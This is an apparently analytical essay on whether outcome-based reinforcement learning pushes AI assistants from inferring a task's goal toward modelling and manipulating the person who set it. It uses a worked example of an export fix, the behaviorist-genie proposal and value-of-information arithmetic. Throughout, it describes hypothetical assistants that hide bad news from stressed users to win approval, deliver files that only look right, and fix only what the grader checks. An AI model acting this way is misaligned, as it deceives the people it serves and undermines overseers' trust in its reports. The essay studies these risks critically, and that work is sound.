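# Does training on results push AI systems from inferring the task's goal to modelling the person who set it?

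## Background: inferring a goal, modelling a person and training on results

An AI assistant built on a language model takes instructions in ordinary language, and such instructions leave a lot unsaid. Suppose a sales analyst with a meeting in twenty minutes types only "fix the export". The export is a script that copies the month's orders from a database into a spreadsheet, and since yesterday the spreadsheet has been missing orders.

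*Task-goal inference* means working out what result an instruction should bring about. The assistant can do much of its work through this alone. It finds one export script in the project folder, sees in the log that last night's run stopped early, and concludes that the user needs a complete spreadsheet before the meeting. It then repairs the script, runs it, checks the row count against the database, and hands over the file.

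The same assistant could also form a picture of the analyst herself. Her earlier messages suggest that she does not read code and that she wrongly blames the spreadsheet program. She is typing fast and making mistakes, so she is probably under stress. She may resent a clarifying question, and she will not like hearing that last month's file was short as well. An assistant's *instructor model* is everything it represents about its instructor, the person who gives it its task, including that person's goal, beliefs, habits, moods and likely reactions. Some of this would improve the assistant's help, for example by leading it to keep the reply short and free of jargon. Some of it could also help the assistant hide problems from her. If it predicts that she will only glance at the first screen of rows, it could hand over a file that merely looks right at a glance. If it predicts that she will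 be annoyed about last month's file, it could avoid mentioning it. Instructor models range from the goal alone to detailed forecasts of how a person will react.

### The behaviorist genie

The difference between inferring the goal and modelling the person matters a great deal to a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment and mathematics, he described a "behaviorist genie". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" for an AI that pursues a series of limited goals set by its user. A behaviorist genie is allowed to understand material objects and technology extremely well, but to model minds only with a class of models that its designers have approved. The name alludes to behaviorism, B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, and to a time when scientists lost standing by talking about what goes on inside people's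 heads.

Yudkowsky wanted such a system because several separate dangers seem to require a detailed model of minds. An AI that understands its programmers well can deceive or manipulate them. One that understands AI minds can more easily improve itself. An AI that models minds in detail might also model distant hostile superintelligences, or commit what he calls mindcrime, which is harm done to a simulated person if the simulation is detailed enough to have experiences. Restricting the AI's models of minds would reduce all of these dangers and still leave it able to do important engineering. He thought designers would still have to solve the rest of the safety problem, including most of corrigibility, which is an AI's readiness to let its operators correct it or switch it off.

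A genie with no idea of what anybody wants would be hard to instruct, so the proposal includes, in a parenthesis, a possible exception for the programmers. The system could have a more sophisticated model of *some* of their intentions, though still "not one good enough to psychologically manipulate the programmers". In the export example, such an exception would let the assistant model which file the analyst means, when she needs it and how complete it has to be, but not predict that she won't scroll past the first screen. However, the same observation can support both kinds of inference. From "Twenty minutes to go", the assistant can infer that speed matters and also that she will have no time to check.

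Arbital sketches two ways to build such a genie. In the first, the genie detects internally any modelling problem that might turn into modelling a mind, and routes it to the approved class. It therefore needs a reliable way to tell when it is modelling a human or, Yudkowsky adds, something else that humans have partly affected. In an office, that covers nearly everything, including a database of what people bought and a script shaped by the habits of the colleague who wrote it. The second is an AI with known algorithms that cannot improve itself and that its designers have made poor at modelling humans. Human monitors might then approve each new subject it takes up, and never approve "strategies for programmer manipulation". Yudkowsky saw a weakness in this approach too, because somebody would have to check every request by hand if the system tried to open a new human-modelling domain every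 second.

Yudkowsky called the restriction very severe, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. Yudkowsky kept the idea anyway. In *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he mentioned that he was writing a list of principles for a limited AI into a work of fiction, and a forum post, *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, reproduces such a list. Its entry on behaviorism reads, "The Thing shall not model other minds in predictively-accurate detail." Another entry would keep domains of thought apart, so that the system does not reason about its operators while it is designing a machine part. This second safeguard allows a model of the operators, preferably a behavioristic one, but restricts when the system may use it. In the export example, the assistant might know that the analyst is in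 a hurry but would not use that knowledge when deciding which rows belong in the file.

### Why a limit might be worth having

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the fullest case for avoiding such models. It distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they have got it, such as approval or what looks good after a limited time for thought. It uses "human model" to mean a model of those procedures, such as a highly accurate predictor of whether people will answer yes or no to a description of an outcome.

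Their main example is a powerful AI that its designers want to use to plan a new city's mass-transit system. The designers are not sure they have made it safe, so they run it in a sandbox on data from an invented city, and then on stranger invented cities to see whether it copes. The AI produces reasonable-looking transit designs, with metrics and arguments in their favour. The designers then have to decide whether to run it on the real city.

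Kumar and Garrabrant answer that it depends on whether the system models humans. If it does not, a design that looks good to people is decent evidence of a good design, since only knowledge of transit could have made it look good. If it does, the design will be partly suited to moving passengers and partly suited to winning approval. Where those aims conflict, the sandbox test cannot show which one the design serves, because the test is itself a human judgement. They argue that the more information a system's outputs share with the process that audits them, the less independent the audit is.

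A little arithmetic makes the size of the effect easier to see (the numbers are illustrative and not theirs). Let $p$ be the chance that a design is good, and suppose good designs always pass inspection. Let $q$ be the chance that a bad design passes too. Then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, a pass means the design is good about 91% of the time. If knowledge of the inspectors raises $q$ to $0.8$ and changes nothing else, the figure falls to about 56%. The system is no worse at designing transit, but a pass is now weaker evidence that the design is good. Human modelling could also raise $p$, since a planner who understands passengers should design better routes, so the argument holds only if the gain in $p$ is too small to offset the rise in $q$.

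Leaving human models out does not fully solve this. If designers reject every design in which they spot a flaw, then adjust the system and try again, they select for flaws they cannot spot. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge the problem, but they think this outer loop exerts weaker pressure than a system that searches for approval inside its own planning, because the loop runs far less often. They compare it to an exam, where a student's mark reflects knowledge of the material if they studied the material, but increasingly reflects skill at passing the paper if they studied past papers.

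Their other main worry is mistakes in building the system. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. A good psychological model of people helps a system find their oversights, hide things from them and predict how they will respond. Designers shouldn't expect the first powerful system to match its design exactly, so they want systems *near* the intended one to be safe as well. If the system models people, a small error in how it uses that model might be enough to make it manipulative. The same size of error is less of a risk in a system that knows only about track gauges and timetables, because it knows less that it could use to manipulate people.

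These arguments are conceptual and untested by experiment, and Kumar and Garrabrant do not present them as decisive. They admit that it is hard to say how a system without human models would be useful, and that even supposedly independent tasks carry information about the people who set them, as designing a transit system does because it is meant for passengers. They add that developers could lower the chance of human models arising "by default" through the choice of training data, since an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to acquire them than one trained on human text and video. Today's language models are in the latter group, so the practical issue is less whether they can model people than what further training leads them to do with that ability.

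### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers then usually train it on examples of good responses, followed by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this last stage works. Developers give the model a prompt, rate the responses it writes, and update it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. They repeat this many times.

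In symbols, the model is a *policy* $\pi_\theta$: given a prompt $x$, it produces a response $y$ with some probability, and $\theta$ stands for the internal numbers that training adjusts. With $R(x,y)$ as the score, or reward, training tries to raise the expected score

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right].$$

One common method has the model write a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's scores. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) uses a version in which response $i$ gets the value $A_i = (R_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $R_i$ is its score, $\mu$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the model tries eight times to repair the export, and each attempt scores 1 if every order appears in the file and 0 otherwise. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard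 deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update then makes the two successful responses more likely and the six failures less likely.

Nothing in this calculation records *why* an attempt scored well. If a success came from reading the log carefully, training strengthens whatever led the model to read the log. If it came from guessing what the grader would overlook, training strengthens that. (The *grader* is whatever assigns the score in training, and it need not be the instructor. The analyst may never rate anything.)

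*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a policy trained only to maximise a learned score may exploit errors in that score, so the objective usually subtracts a penalty equal to $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model. The reference is often the same model before reinforcement learning. The penalty discourages all changes in the model's responses, whether or not they have to do with people.

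### Approval, automatic checks and feedback on the steps

What training strengthens depends on where the score comes from. An *approval reward* comes from a person's judgement or reaction, or from a model trained to predict it. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The reward model can then score millions of responses that no person reads. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to a combination of ideas from economics, philosophy and optimal control. The reaction may also come directly from users, as when OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update. In the export example, an approval reward would be the analyst's click when the file arrives, or a rater's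 opinion of the reply.

A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known correct one or running a set of code tests. Here a short program would count the rows in the spreadsheet and compare the total with the database. A reassuring message would not affect the score. Developers can use more than one kind of score. OpenAI says the factors in its reward signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response.

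Both of these normally score how things turned out, and training on them is *outcome-based*, meaning that it rewards the final result or the reaction to it, whatever the steps were. Process reward is feedback on the steps themselves. A scorer would give the assistant credit for consulting the log before it edits the script, and mark it down for deleting a failing check, before anyone knew whether the file was complete. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared the two on school-style mathematics. Its results suggest that outcome feedback needs fewer human labels when only the final answer has to be right, and that feedback on the steps, or something approximating it, helps when the reasoning has to be right as well. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that the models which score steps are learned, so they can be biased and a policy can exploit them, whereas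 a trustworthy check on the final answer is hard to cheat but doesn't show which steps were useful.

### The question of drift

*Drift* is a change during training that makes a system's behaviour depend on more facts about the instructor or the grader. The assistant has drifted if an early version mentions last month's missing orders to everyone and a later version mentions them only to people who seem likely to take it well. It has also drifted if its repairs to the script come to depend on which rows the grader's test happens to count. Getting better at the job is not drift, so a later version that repairs the script more reliably using the same facts has not drifted.

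The question is whether training on results steadily pushes AI systems from inferring the task's goal to modelling the person who set it, both when the score is somebody's approval and when it is an automatic check. The behaviorist genie raises the harder question of whether a system whose behaviour at first depended on the task's goal, and on nothing else about the person who set it, would stay that way under further training on results.

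## How much of the instructor a system models, and how to tell

A system's model of its instructor can contain anything from only the wording of a request to a plan for handling the person who made it. The table sorts these possibilities into seven grades, using the example of the analyst who typed "fix the export".

| Grade | What the system represents | In the export example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal words | The wording of the instruction | Something named "export" needs a change |
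| Goal | The result that the instruction should bring about | She needs a complete spreadsheet before the meeting |
| Knowledge and beliefs | What the instructor knows or wrongly believes | She thinks the spreadsheet program is losing the orders |
| Lasting preferences and habits | What she usually likes and does | She doesn't read code and checks only the first screen of rows |
| Present mood | How she feels now | She is under stress |
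| Predicted reaction | How she will respond to a given output | News about last month's file will annoy her |
| Ways to change the reaction | What would make her respond differently | She will ask fewer questions if the bad news comes last |

The order runs from facts that mostly help with the task to facts that mostly help with handling the person, but a system need not acquire them in that order. For example, it could predict that the analyst will be annoyed without any idea of what she believes about the spreadsheet program.

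A system that can predict a person's reaction needs little more to influence it. Let $\hat r(y)$ be the system's forecast of how well the analyst will receive a reply $y$. If the system can compute this forecast for several drafts, it can steer her reaction by sending the draft with the highest value, without a separate theory of persuasion.

### Reading goals without reading minds

Research on infants suggests that an observer can represent what a person is after without representing anything about her mind. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, proposed that one-year-olds interpret actions through a "teleological stance", which relates an action to its end state and the constraints of the situation, but not to mental states. In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely explain that an observer takes a movement to be aimed at an end state if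 it is the most efficient way of reaching that state in the given surroundings. Suppose an agent jumps on its way across a floor and stops beside an object. The jump makes sense as a way of getting to the object if there was a barrier in the agent's path, but not if the floor was clear. Infants interpret actions this way from about six months, and they do it for boxes and animated shapes as well as for people.

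The same rule lets an observer infer a missing piece, such as the goal of a failed attempt, the next action when the surroundings change, or an obstacle that is out of sight. An assistant can do all three with the export. If last night's run stopped partway through the month's orders, the goal was presumably to export the whole month. If someone has since moved the database, the script should read from the new location. If the analyst wants the file in a format from the 1990s, some old program probably has to open it.

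Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, gave language models a task much like this. A simulated person on a grid wants a gem behind locked doors. In one scenario the person walks up to a red door and types, "Can you get the red key?" The agent should infer which gem the person wants, notice that a yellow door also blocks the way, and bring both keys. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both now old, did about as well as 52 human participants. Saad and colleagues call the ability theory of mind, psychologists' term for attributing mental states to others. In this scenario, though, the request, the person's movements and the map give the agent all the information it needs, so a system with no concept of a mind could also succeed. Csibra and Gergely make the same point about infants, whose success at reading goals does not show whether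 they attributed mental states.

The teleological stance is somewhat harder to apply to instructions. Csibra and Gergely note that communicative actions call for other kinds of inference. Jumping over a barrier directly brings the jumper closer to something, but typing "fix the export" only helps get the export fixed if someone reads it as a request.

Butterfill and Apperly take a similar approach to beliefs in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013). A person can avoid poisonous food by its smell without any concept of poison, and they ask whether something simpler than a belief could stand in for beliefs in the same way. They supplement goals with two relations between a person and an object. A person *encounters* an object when it is near enough, well enough lit and not hidden, and *registers* it at the place where they most recently encountered it. A person cannot act on an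 object they have never encountered, and they succeed only if they register it where it really is. If they register it in the wrong place, they act as though it were there. This is enough to predict that a man who saw a melon go into one box but missed its move to another will reach into the first.

An assistant could keep such a record for the analyst. If she last opened the export folder on Monday and a colleague moved it on Tuesday, the assistant could use the record to predict that she will look in the old place. But the record can't account for mistakes about identity. Suppose "March orders" and "Export 3" are shortcuts to the same file, and the analyst has "March orders" open while she looks for "Export 3". According to the record, she has already found the file, so she has no reason to keep searching. A system that understands why she is still looking has more than a minimal theory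 of mind.

Butterfill and Apperly describe what a creature *could* represent, without claiming that infants or chimpanzees work this way. But there is some evidence that the lower grades can exist without the higher ones. Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but at that time no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

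### A limit on representation and a limit on use

A *representation limit* restricts what a system represents about its instructor to the task's goal and nothing more. A *use limit* restricts what the system acts on: once its estimate of the goal is fixed, nothing else about the instructor changes its output. Let $\hat g$ be that estimate, $w$ the state of the task (the script, the log and the database), $z$ everything else about the instructor, and $y$ the output. The use limit requires that, for every $z$,

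$$P(y \mid \hat g, w, z) = P(y \mid \hat g, w).$$

A system can break the representation limit while keeping the use limit. Suppose the analyst writes, "The spreadsheet program is eating my orders again." The assistant works out that she has blamed the wrong program, infers that she wants her orders back and doesn't care about the program itself, and repairs the script. It has broken the representation limit by representing her false belief. But it has kept the use limit if it would send the same file and message to a colleague who wanted the same thing and knew that the script was at fault, since it would then have used her belief only as evidence about the goal.

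The opposite can also happen. Training might give an assistant a habit of answering misspelt messages briefly, even though it has no internal representation of haste or stress. On a strict reading of "represents", the assistant has kept the representation limit. But it breaks the use limit, because its output depends on the analyst's state even when the goal is the same.

Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie has a representation limit, while the fictional rule that keeps domains of thought apart is closer to a use limit. Use limits look more practical for language models, which are trained on an enormous amount of text about people, but a rich model of a person may be hard to keep from affecting behaviour where it shouldn't. Butterfill and Apperly describe an experiment in which adults took longer to identify where a ball was when an onlooker had a false belief about its location, even though that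 belief was irrelevant to the task. Human reaction times are only a loose guide to language models, but they show that an irrelevant representation can affect behaviour.

### Varying one thing at a time

The use limit suggests a simple test in which the tester holds the goal fixed, changes one fact about the instructor's beliefs, mood or likely reaction, and sees whether the output changes. In the export example, the tester would first state the goal in full: every order from March, in this folder, by ten o'clock, with a note of any other faults found. One version of the prompt would then add that the analyst is having a pleasant morning, and another that she has already shouted at two people. Other pairs could vary whether she blames the spreadsheet program, or whether she will check every row or only glance at the file.

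A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester has to compare rates. Suppose the assistant reports last month's missing orders in 90 of 100 runs when the analyst is cheerful and in 60 of 100 when she is angry. Her mood has then kept the information from her in about 30 runs out of 100. To see whether training changes this gap, the tester could run the same prompts on copies of the model from before and after it. If the gap was 5 points before and 30 after, the model's behaviour has come to depend more on her mood.

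The tester also has to change the goal, from March's orders to April's, while keeping the analyst's beliefs, mood and likely reaction the same. The file should then be different. Without this second test, an assistant that sent everyone the same useless file would get a perfect score.

Stating the goal in full matters because mood can be evidence about the goal. If the analyst types only "fix the export" and is plainly in a panic, she may need just the totals for her meeting. The assistant could then change its output without breaking the use limit, because her mood has changed its estimate of the goal. The tester could ask the assistant to write down the goal before it starts, but this is only a partial check, because the assistant may act on a different goal from the one it writes down.

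Another difficulty is that a tester cannot make the analyst angry in a prompt without changing the words, so the assistant may be responding to the words and not to her anger. Research on animals has the same problem. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, describes how psychologists use John Stuart Mill's method of difference, varying what a person can see and watching whether a chimpanzee responds. But changing what a person sees also changes something observable, such as the direction of her head. Psychologists therefore add Mill's method of agreement, bringing about the same mental state in many different ways. A tester could convey the analyst's anger through capital letters, clipped sentences, a complaint about a colleague or a plain statement that she is angry. If the assistant's behaviour changes only when the prompt uses capitals, it is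 responding to the capitals and not to her anger. A 2026 experiment uses a similar design to vary what a model believes about its grader.

### Why finding a representation is not enough

Researchers can also look inside the model. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect some property from a network's internal activity, and researchers have trained probes for attributes of a model's user. If a probe can detect from the activity alone that the analyst is in a hurry, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

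Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can detect information a network didn't need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some of the networks, every main verb in the training sentences was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. In one type of network, a probe for tense was still right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from word representations already trained on text. When that type of network started with random representations instead, the probe's accuracy fell from about 82% to 61%.

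These networks were tiny by current standards, but the same difficulty applies to drift. If a probe finds the user's mood in a language model after reinforcement learning, the model may have learned to represent it during earlier training on text. A researcher would at least need to run the probe on the model from before reinforcement learning too. A failed probe doesn't show that the representation is absent, because a different probe might have found it. Both problems make it hard to verify a limit on what a model represents.

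A stronger check is to change the representation itself. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the objection that correlations are easy to find, and discusses experiments that alter the activity pattern for a proposition such as "Black tile on e4" in a board game. In the export example, a researcher could leave the analyst's message untouched and shift the internal pattern from "in a hurry" to "has all afternoon". If the goal is fully specified and the reply still changes, the model is using that representation. This also avoids the problem of changing the words.

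### The logical problem

An assistant that passes every test of whether it responds to what the analyst knows may understand her mind, or it may just have learned how people behave. Animal researchers have argued over a similar question for more than twenty years.

The dispute grew out of experiments in which a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee competed for hidden food. The subordinate went for the food more often when the dominant had not seen where it was. A natural explanation is that the subordinate understood what the dominant knew. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, replied that the subordinate needed only a rule about behaviour: leave the food alone if the dominant was present and facing it when it was put there. Any mind reader has to infer mental states from observable cues, so a rule linking the cue directly to the behaviour is always a rival explanation. *Nonhuman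 Mindreading*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Robert Lurz's name for this rival, the "complementary behavior-reading hypothesis". The difficulty of ruling it out is called the *logical problem*.

Povinelli and Vonk proposed a different kind of experiment. A chimpanzee would try on two buckets, a red one that leaves her in darkness and a blue one that she can see through. She would then meet people wearing these buckets for the first time. They reasoned that if she begged only from the person in the blue bucket, she must be drawing on her own experience of seeing. The philosopher Kristin Andrews argued that this experiment is open to their own criticism. Lurz and Krachun suggested using glass that makes a small grape look large, to test whether a chimpanzee expects a competitor to choose by appearance. *Nonhuman Mindreading* argues, however, that an animal could learn that things look large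 through the glass as a fact about objects, without thinking about minds.

Halina's answer is the most convincing. She accepts that no single experiment can exclude a behavioural rule, but points out that every theoretical claim in science has the same problem. The evidence comes from many experiments together. Chimpanzees treat a person as not seeing when she faces away, when her eyes are closed and when something opaque blocks her view. If these situations have nothing observable in common, the best explanation is that the animals group them by what the person can see.

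The difference between modelling minds and modelling behaviour matters less for AI safety than for psychology. A system that has learned from thousands of cases that people like this analyst never scroll down can pass her a bad file as easily as one that models how she thinks. Butterfill and Apperly imagine a demon that has a complete record of everyone's behaviour and unlimited computing power, and so could predict what people do without any theory of mind. A rule that banned models of minds but permitted models of behaviour would permit this demon. The fictional list of principles and Kumar and Garrabrant's definition of a human model both avoid this problem because they depend on how accurately a system predicts people rather than how it does so.

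A developer who claims that a system stays within some boundary should therefore say which facts about people its outputs depend on, and in which situations anyone has checked this. "It only models the task" is too vague to test. Distinguishing between modelling minds and modelling behaviour still helps in judging how far a result will generalise. An assistant that relies on spelling mistakes to detect haste will fail when the analyst turns on a spell checker, but one that groups many different signs of haste will probably recognise a new one.

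### Where the goal ends

Saad and colleagues excluded irrelevant instructions and those containing false information from their task, because these would have shifted it from inferring goals towards things such as detecting deception or sarcasm. In those cases it is hardest to separate inferring the goal from modelling the instructor.

The first case is an instruction that rests on a false belief. The analyst writes, "Reinstall the spreadsheet program so I get all my orders," but reinstalling it won't bring back any orders. A purely teleological reader has trouble with this request because it is an inefficient way to get what she wants. Csibra and Gergely think that even adults normally appeal to mental states only when they have reason to think those states differ from reality, as the analyst's belief does here. So the assistant may have to represent her mistake to see that her request won't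 achieve her goal. It can still keep the use limit by repairing the script and explaining that the script was at fault and the spreadsheet program was fine, which it could tell anyone who wanted the same file.

Sarcasm is harder to fit into the test. "Wonderful, another perfect export" is a complaint if the analyst has seen the gaps in the file, and probably sincere if she hasn't opened it. A tester can't vary what she knows while holding the goal fixed, because changing what she knows changes what she is asking for. Her knowledge, and perhaps her irritation, are evidence about the goal. The use limit applies once the assistant has understood the complaint and has to decide whether to tell an irritated person about last month as well.

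Suppose the analyst has been up since five and writes, "Just tell me if it's done." A long answer would fail her even if it were all true, so it seems right to include brevity in the goal. But almost anything could be added to the goal this way. A system could reason that she wants a calm morning, include calm in the goal, and leave last month's missing orders out of its answer. It would formally have kept the use limit, because its output depended only on its estimate of the goal. The limit therefore does very little unless something restricts what may count as the goal.

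Developers could restrict the description of the instructor's goal to what she would accept if she read it. She would presumably accept "a short answer", but not "a short answer that hides a problem with last month's file". A stricter version would include only what she asked for. This would be easier to check, but it would make the assistant less helpful to people who are too tired to say so. Developers could also let mood affect length and tone while requiring the same important facts in every version. That gives up the strict use limit but protects the analyst from the omission that would hurt her most.

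### Instructor, grader and developer

The analyst is the only person discussed so far, but training also involves a grader and a developer, who decides how to train the system and what it should do. The instructor, grader and developer may be one person, as when a hobbyist trains a small model, gives it tasks and rates its answers. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers build the genie and instruct it. For a commercial assistant, the instructor might be the analyst, the grader a paid rater or a row-counting program, and the developer a company that neither the analyst nor the rater has dealt with.

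What a system can learn from its score depends on who or what produces it. If the reward is the analyst's own click, an assistant that predicts her reaction also predicts its score. If a rater scores the reply, the assistant may learn what reassures raters and then use it on the analyst, who might have preferred the bad news. If a program scores the reply by counting rows, the assistant has no one's reactions to model, but it can still learn which rows the program counts.

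The tests therefore have to vary facts about the grader separately from facts about the instructor. An assistant might treat cheerful and angry analysts alike and still repair only the part of the file that the automatic check inspects. It would keep the use limit with respect to the instructor, but its behaviour would depend on the grader. A system is *reward-seeking* when it acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even where the user or developer wants something else. Such a system can have a very poor model of the person who typed the request.

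## The argument that training rewards richer models of the instructor

The case for expecting drift begins with the score. If a fact about the analyst affects which reply scores best, an assistant that takes the fact into account can outscore one that ignores it, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well. The argument needs four premises:

1. The score depends on facts about the instructor beyond what her words reveal.
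2. A policy that uses those facts scores higher.
3. Training finds such policies.
4. No cost of equal size pushes back.

If all four premises hold for some fact, training should make the assistant's behaviour depend on that fact, even if the assistant began by inferring only the task's goal. But the premises might hold for what the analyst knows about file formats and fail for her taste in music, so anyone who makes the argument has to make it separately for each fact.

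### What a fact about the instructor is worth

The *value of information* of a variable is how much the best achievable expected score rises when a system can observe the variable before acting. Let $x$ be the instruction, $M$ a variable about the instructor, such as her mood, and $m$ one of its values. With $a$ for the assistant's action and $R$ for the score,

$$\mathrm{VoI}(M; x) = \mathbb{E}_{m \mid x}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a, m, x]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a, x].$$

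The first term is the average score of an assistant that learns $m$ and then picks the best action for that value. The second is the score of an assistant that has to pick one action knowing only the instruction.

The difference is never negative, because an assistant that has observed $m$ can always ignore it. It is zero when the same action is best for every value of $M$. Suppose that stress makes the analyst rate every reply ten points lower. The score then depends on her mood, but knowing her mood doesn't help the assistant, because the same reply is best whether she is calm or stressed. So a fact can satisfy the first premise without satisfying the second.

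"Value" here means value to the score. A fact can raise the score and leave the analyst worse off.

### Two facts worth the same amount

Two small cases, with invented numbers, show how different the gains can be. In the first, the analyst's company dropped an old file format last week, although files in that format still open. "Fix the export" could mean she wants the file in the old format (goal A, with probability 0.7) or the new one (goal B, with probability 0.3). The probability that she knows about the change is 0.4. If she knows, she wants the new format with probability 0.6, and if she doesn't, with probability 0.1. The score is 1 if she gets the file she wanted and 0 if not.

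An assistant that can't tell whether she knows should always produce the old format, and it succeeds 70% of the time. An assistant that can tell should produce the new format when she knows and the old one when she doesn't. Its success rate is

$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.78.$$

In the second case, the instruction states the goal in full and the assistant has already repaired the script. It can send either a candid report, which mentions that last month's file was also short, or a reassuring one, which leaves this out. The score is the analyst's approval. She is calm with probability 0.8 and stressed with probability 0.2. She approves of the candid report with probability 0.95 when calm and 0.40 when stressed, and of the reassuring report with probability 0.80 either way.

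An assistant that can't tell her mood should always be candid, since this earns $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.84$ and reassurance earns only 0.80. If it can tell her mood, it should be candid when she is calm and reassuring when she is stressed, which earns

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.92.$$

Both gains are 0.08, so the score does not distinguish them. Over 100 requests, the first assistant gives eight more people the file they wanted, while the second gets eight more approvals. All eight approvals come from the 20 stressed people, whom the second assistant no longer tells about last month's missing orders.

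In the first case, the assistant breaks only the representation limit, because it uses what she knows only to estimate her goal. In the second, it also breaks the use limit, because her mood changes the report even though her goal stays the same.

An assistant that ignores the analyst's mood could still be dishonest. If 30% of analysts were stressed instead of 20%, telling everyone about the missing orders would score 0.785 and reassuring everyone would score 0.80, so the best policy that ignores mood would hide the missing orders from everybody. An assistant that learned to detect mood under this score would be more candid, because it would tell the calm analysts. The use limit stops an assistant from singling out people who react badly to bad news, but the score would still reward leaving bad news out.

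### What makes the gains disappear

The two gains need different remedies. In the format case, the developer could have the analyst state which format she wants, which raises the probability of one goal to 1. Her knowledge of the company's change then adds nothing. Stating the goal would not help in the mood case, where it is already known. There the developer has to replace approval with an accurate check that counts the rows and confirms that the report mentions last month's gap. The candid report then scores 1 and the reassuring one 0, whatever the analyst's mood.

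An accurate check alone would not change the format case, because the assistant would still have to work out which file the instructor wanted. If the specification were also complete, modelling the instructor would bring no gain in either case, and the argument would not apply to them. Real tasks rarely have both a complete specification and an accurate check. Later sections examine the evidence on how often the score depends on the instructor's beliefs, her approval or the quirks of an automatic check.

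Another obstacle is that an assistant rarely observes a mood directly and has to rely on clues, which improve approval less. Suppose typing errors appear in the earlier messages of 80% of stressed analysts and 10% of calm ones. In every 100 analysts, an assistant that sends the reassuring report whenever it sees errors reassures 16 of the 20 who are stressed and, by mistake, 8 of the 80 who are calm. Its approval rate is 0.892, so the clue adds 0.052, about two thirds of the gain from knowing the analyst's mood directly. If stressed and calm analysts made errors equally often, the clue would add nothing, and without another clue, no policy could make use of mood.

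### Reading the incentive from a diagram

A developer usually won't have such numbers, but may know what causes what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a developer can conclude from that alone. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes stand for the system's decision and its score. To check whether a fact could have value, the developer adds an arrow from the fact to the decision, as though the system could observe it, and looks for a path from the fact to the score that carries information the system doesn't already have.

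The rules for this come from a standard test called d-separation. If a path runs through an intermediate step or a common cause, the system blocks it by observing that variable. If two arrows on the path meet at a common effect, the path is blocked *unless* the system observes the effect or something that the effect causes. In symbols, with $O$ for everything else the system observes, the fact is worth nothing if

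$$M \perp R \mid O, a.$$

In the format case, one arrow runs from what the analyst knows to the goal, and another runs from the goal to the score. A complete instruction amounts to observing the goal, which blocks the path from the analyst's knowledge to the score. In the mood case, one arrow runs from mood to reaction, and another runs from reaction to score. An automatic check removes the arrow from reaction to score.

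Under the rule about common effects, facts about the instructor can be evidence about the goal even when the two are otherwise unrelated, because both affect the message the assistant has read. "Fix the export" may be short because the analyst is in a hurry, or because she wants something simple. If the assistant learns that she is in a hurry, the shortness of the message is weaker evidence that she wants something simple. Her haste therefore carries information about the goal even when nobody's approval affects the score. Facts about the instructor can matter in many more ways than a developer might expect, which is a further reason to state the goal in full.

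Everitt and colleagues proved that their criterion is as good as any that uses the diagram alone. If every path is blocked, the fact has no value. If a path is open, the fact has value under at least one set of numbers that fits the diagram, but not necessarily under the actual numbers. For example, the analyst who rates everything ten points lower under stress has an open path from her mood to the score, but knowing her mood still has no value. They also warn that their results cannot compare the strength of different incentives, so a diagram can rule out drift for a particular fact but cannot show that drift will be large.

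Even when information about a variable has a value of zero, the best policy can still respond to that variable. One of their examples is a university's model that predicts applicants' grades. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attended, the school affects the grade, and the school is an input to the model. Adding race as an input would not improve the predictions, because the model already has the school. Yet the best predictor's output can still respond to race through the school. In the same way, if the analyst's messages reveal her stress completely, a separate reading of her stress has no value, but the policy with the highest approval still treats her differently when she is stressed. The tests in the previous section would detect this difference in treatment.

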